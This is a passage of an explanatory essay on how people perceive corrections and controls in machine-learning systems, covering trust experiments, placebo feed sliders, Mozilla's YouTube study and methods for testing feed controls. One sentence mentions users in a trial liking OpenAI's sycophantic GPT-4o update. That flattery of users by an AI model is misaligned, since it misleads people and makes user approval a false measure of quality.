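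Among these 107 people, believing that the detector was learning made no measurable difference. Those who corrected boxes were more likely to think it had got worse, but the difference was only just significant. Neither their estimates of its accuracy nor their trust in it was significantly lower, though the accuracy estimates came close. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports that corrections reduced both trust and perceived accuracy, "regardless of whether the system accuracy improved". Only the 2020 experiment supports that claim, because accuracy never changed in the new one. The new experiment also reused data from the 2020 one for two of its four groups, so it isn't an independent replication.

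The 2026 paper adds two experiments in which a program sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and listed the five words that had influenced it most. One group gave no corrections, a second corrected the subject when it was wrong and rated the five words, and a third did both and also chose a better list of words. The program was right 80% of the time in every round. Giving corrections had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy in either experiment, one with 144 online workers and the other with 94 students.

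Honeycutt and colleagues think the difference depends on how subjective the corrections are. A box either contains a face or doesn't, so correcting it feels like fixing a machine's mistakes. Choosing the five most relevant words is partly a matter of opinion, so people may feel more as if they are teaching the program their own judgement. This would fit earlier studies in which people liked systems they could adjust to their own taste.

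The idea that correcting objective errors damages trust is plausible, but the experiments are weak evidence for it. The text program explained its answers and the face detector did not, which the researchers acknowledge could account for the difference in trust. A bigger problem is that the people who corrected only the subject of a passage were also correcting objective errors, since every passage clearly belonged to one subject, yet their trust did not fall. Perhaps a single click on the right subject takes too little effort to make an error memorable, in which case effort matters more than subjectivity. An experiment could test this by making people retype the correct subject in full.

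The clearest finding is that people perceived changes in accuracy over time that had not happened. On average, people thought the face detector became less accurate between the first round and the last, and people in both text experiments thought the program became more accurate, but all three systems stayed at 80%. A team that judged its corrections by asking users whether the model had improved would have been wrong in all three experiments. User approval can be just as misleading outside the laboratory, as it was when users in a trial liked OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

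### Controls that do nothing

People may also think a control works when it doesn't. Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in *The illusion of control*, gave people a Twitter feed with a slider that was supposed to select posts by popularity. For some people it did, and for others it shuffled the feed at random. People were more satisfied with their feed when they had a slider, whether or not it worked. When the feed didn't match what they had asked for, they often blamed themselves, even if the slider was random. Someone steering a model could waste many rounds trying to improve their corrections when the control is at fault.

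The effect on satisfaction now looks much smaller than it did in 2018. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, repeated the experiment with 762 people from a random sample of US households. Participants browsed a feed for a minute with a working popularity slider, a fake one, a button that only swapped the first two threads, or no control at all. Some participants without a control saw their feed in random order, in case people simply enjoy the variety.

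All the groups were about equally satisfied. The largest difference was between people with the working slider and people with a shuffled feed and no control. It comes to about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with about one point for the fake slider in 2018. One reason the difference was small is that only about 30% of people with a slider used it. In follow-up experiments with 123 regular Twitter users, most used the slider, but its effect was still small.

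Among people who used the fake slider, the estimated chance of feeling clearly in control rose from 8% to 12%. The working slider raised it no more than that. These figures are uncertain, partly because people chose whether to use the slider, and those who did may have differed from the rest. Still, the results give no evidence that people could tell from their sense of control whether the slider worked.

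Having a choice doesn't seem to be enough to create a false sense of control. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people, in which choosing between equivalent options, such as lottery tickets with the same odds, rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted. The results of Hsu and colleagues are consistent with this, since the slider had no apparent effect on people who saw it but didn't use it. The false sense of control may depend on people expecting a control to work, and that expectation is stronger when the control's label states specifically what it will do.

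### Testing the controls on a feed

Researchers can easily check what a popularity slider does in their own experiment because they wrote the code. On a commercial platform, outsiders have to infer what a button does from what people see after pressing it. The largest attempt is probably *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), a Mozilla Foundation report on YouTube's feedback tools, such as "Dislike" and "Don't recommend channel". It used data from 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension.

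Between December 2021 and June 2022, the volunteers shared 567,880,195 video recommendations, according to the extract in infoDOCKET's *YouTube’s ‘Dislike’ Button Doesn’t Do What You Think* (2022). Nobody could compare that many videos by hand, so the researchers trained a machine-learning model to judge how similar two videos were. The researchers used it to study how people's recommendations changed after they pressed a button.

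YouTube's buttons had only a weak effect, preventing less than half of unwanted recommendations, according to Mozilla's report as quoted by Engadget. If the number of unwanted recommendations is the error, the loop gain is below 0.5. A low gain needn't be a problem if the user can repeat the correction and see it work, but a viewer who dislikes one video and soon sees another like it may reasonably give up after the first try. Mozilla also surveyed 2,757 participants about how much control they felt they had, and concluded that people feel the controls don't change their recommendations at all.

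That conclusion is nearly the reverse of the placebo result, since here people saw no effect from controls that had some. A popularity slider rearranges the whole feed at once, but the effect of a "Dislike" is hard to notice because it is spread over later recommendations. Mozilla's participants installed an extension to report bad recommendations, so they were probably more dissatisfied than the average viewer, and any mistakes in the similarity model carry over into the results. The data also describe YouTube in 2022, so they can't show how well newer controls work there or elsewhere.

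Platforms increasingly offer users control over their feeds and promise that this will reduce toxic discussion, according to *Experiments offering social media users the choice to avoid toxic political content* (2026). In the European Union, Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms with recommender systems to set out, in plain language in their terms and conditions, the main parameters behind their recommendations and any options users have for changing them. If a platform offers several options for ordering its content, users must be able to switch between them at any time, directly from the part of the interface where that content appears. The article doesn't set a minimum for how much an option must change the recommendations, so a platform could describe a control honestly and make it easy to find even if the control barely works.

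Users can test some controls themselves. If a feed has a switch labelled "less politics", a user could toss a coin each morning to decide whether to turn it on, then count the political posts among the first 100. Comparing just one day with the next would prove little, because the news changes too. Suppose that after ten days at each setting, the average is 24 posts with the switch off and 21 with it on, and that daily counts have a standard deviation of 6. The standard error of the difference is 6 × √(2/10), or about 2.7 posts, so a difference of 3 could easily be chance. Telling a real difference of that size from chance would take about 32 days at each setting.

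The coin toss doesn't work for a button like "Dislike", because yesterday's clicks may still affect today's feed. A tester could instead set up 20 accounts with the same viewing history, press the button on ten chosen at random, and compare what the two groups see over the following week.
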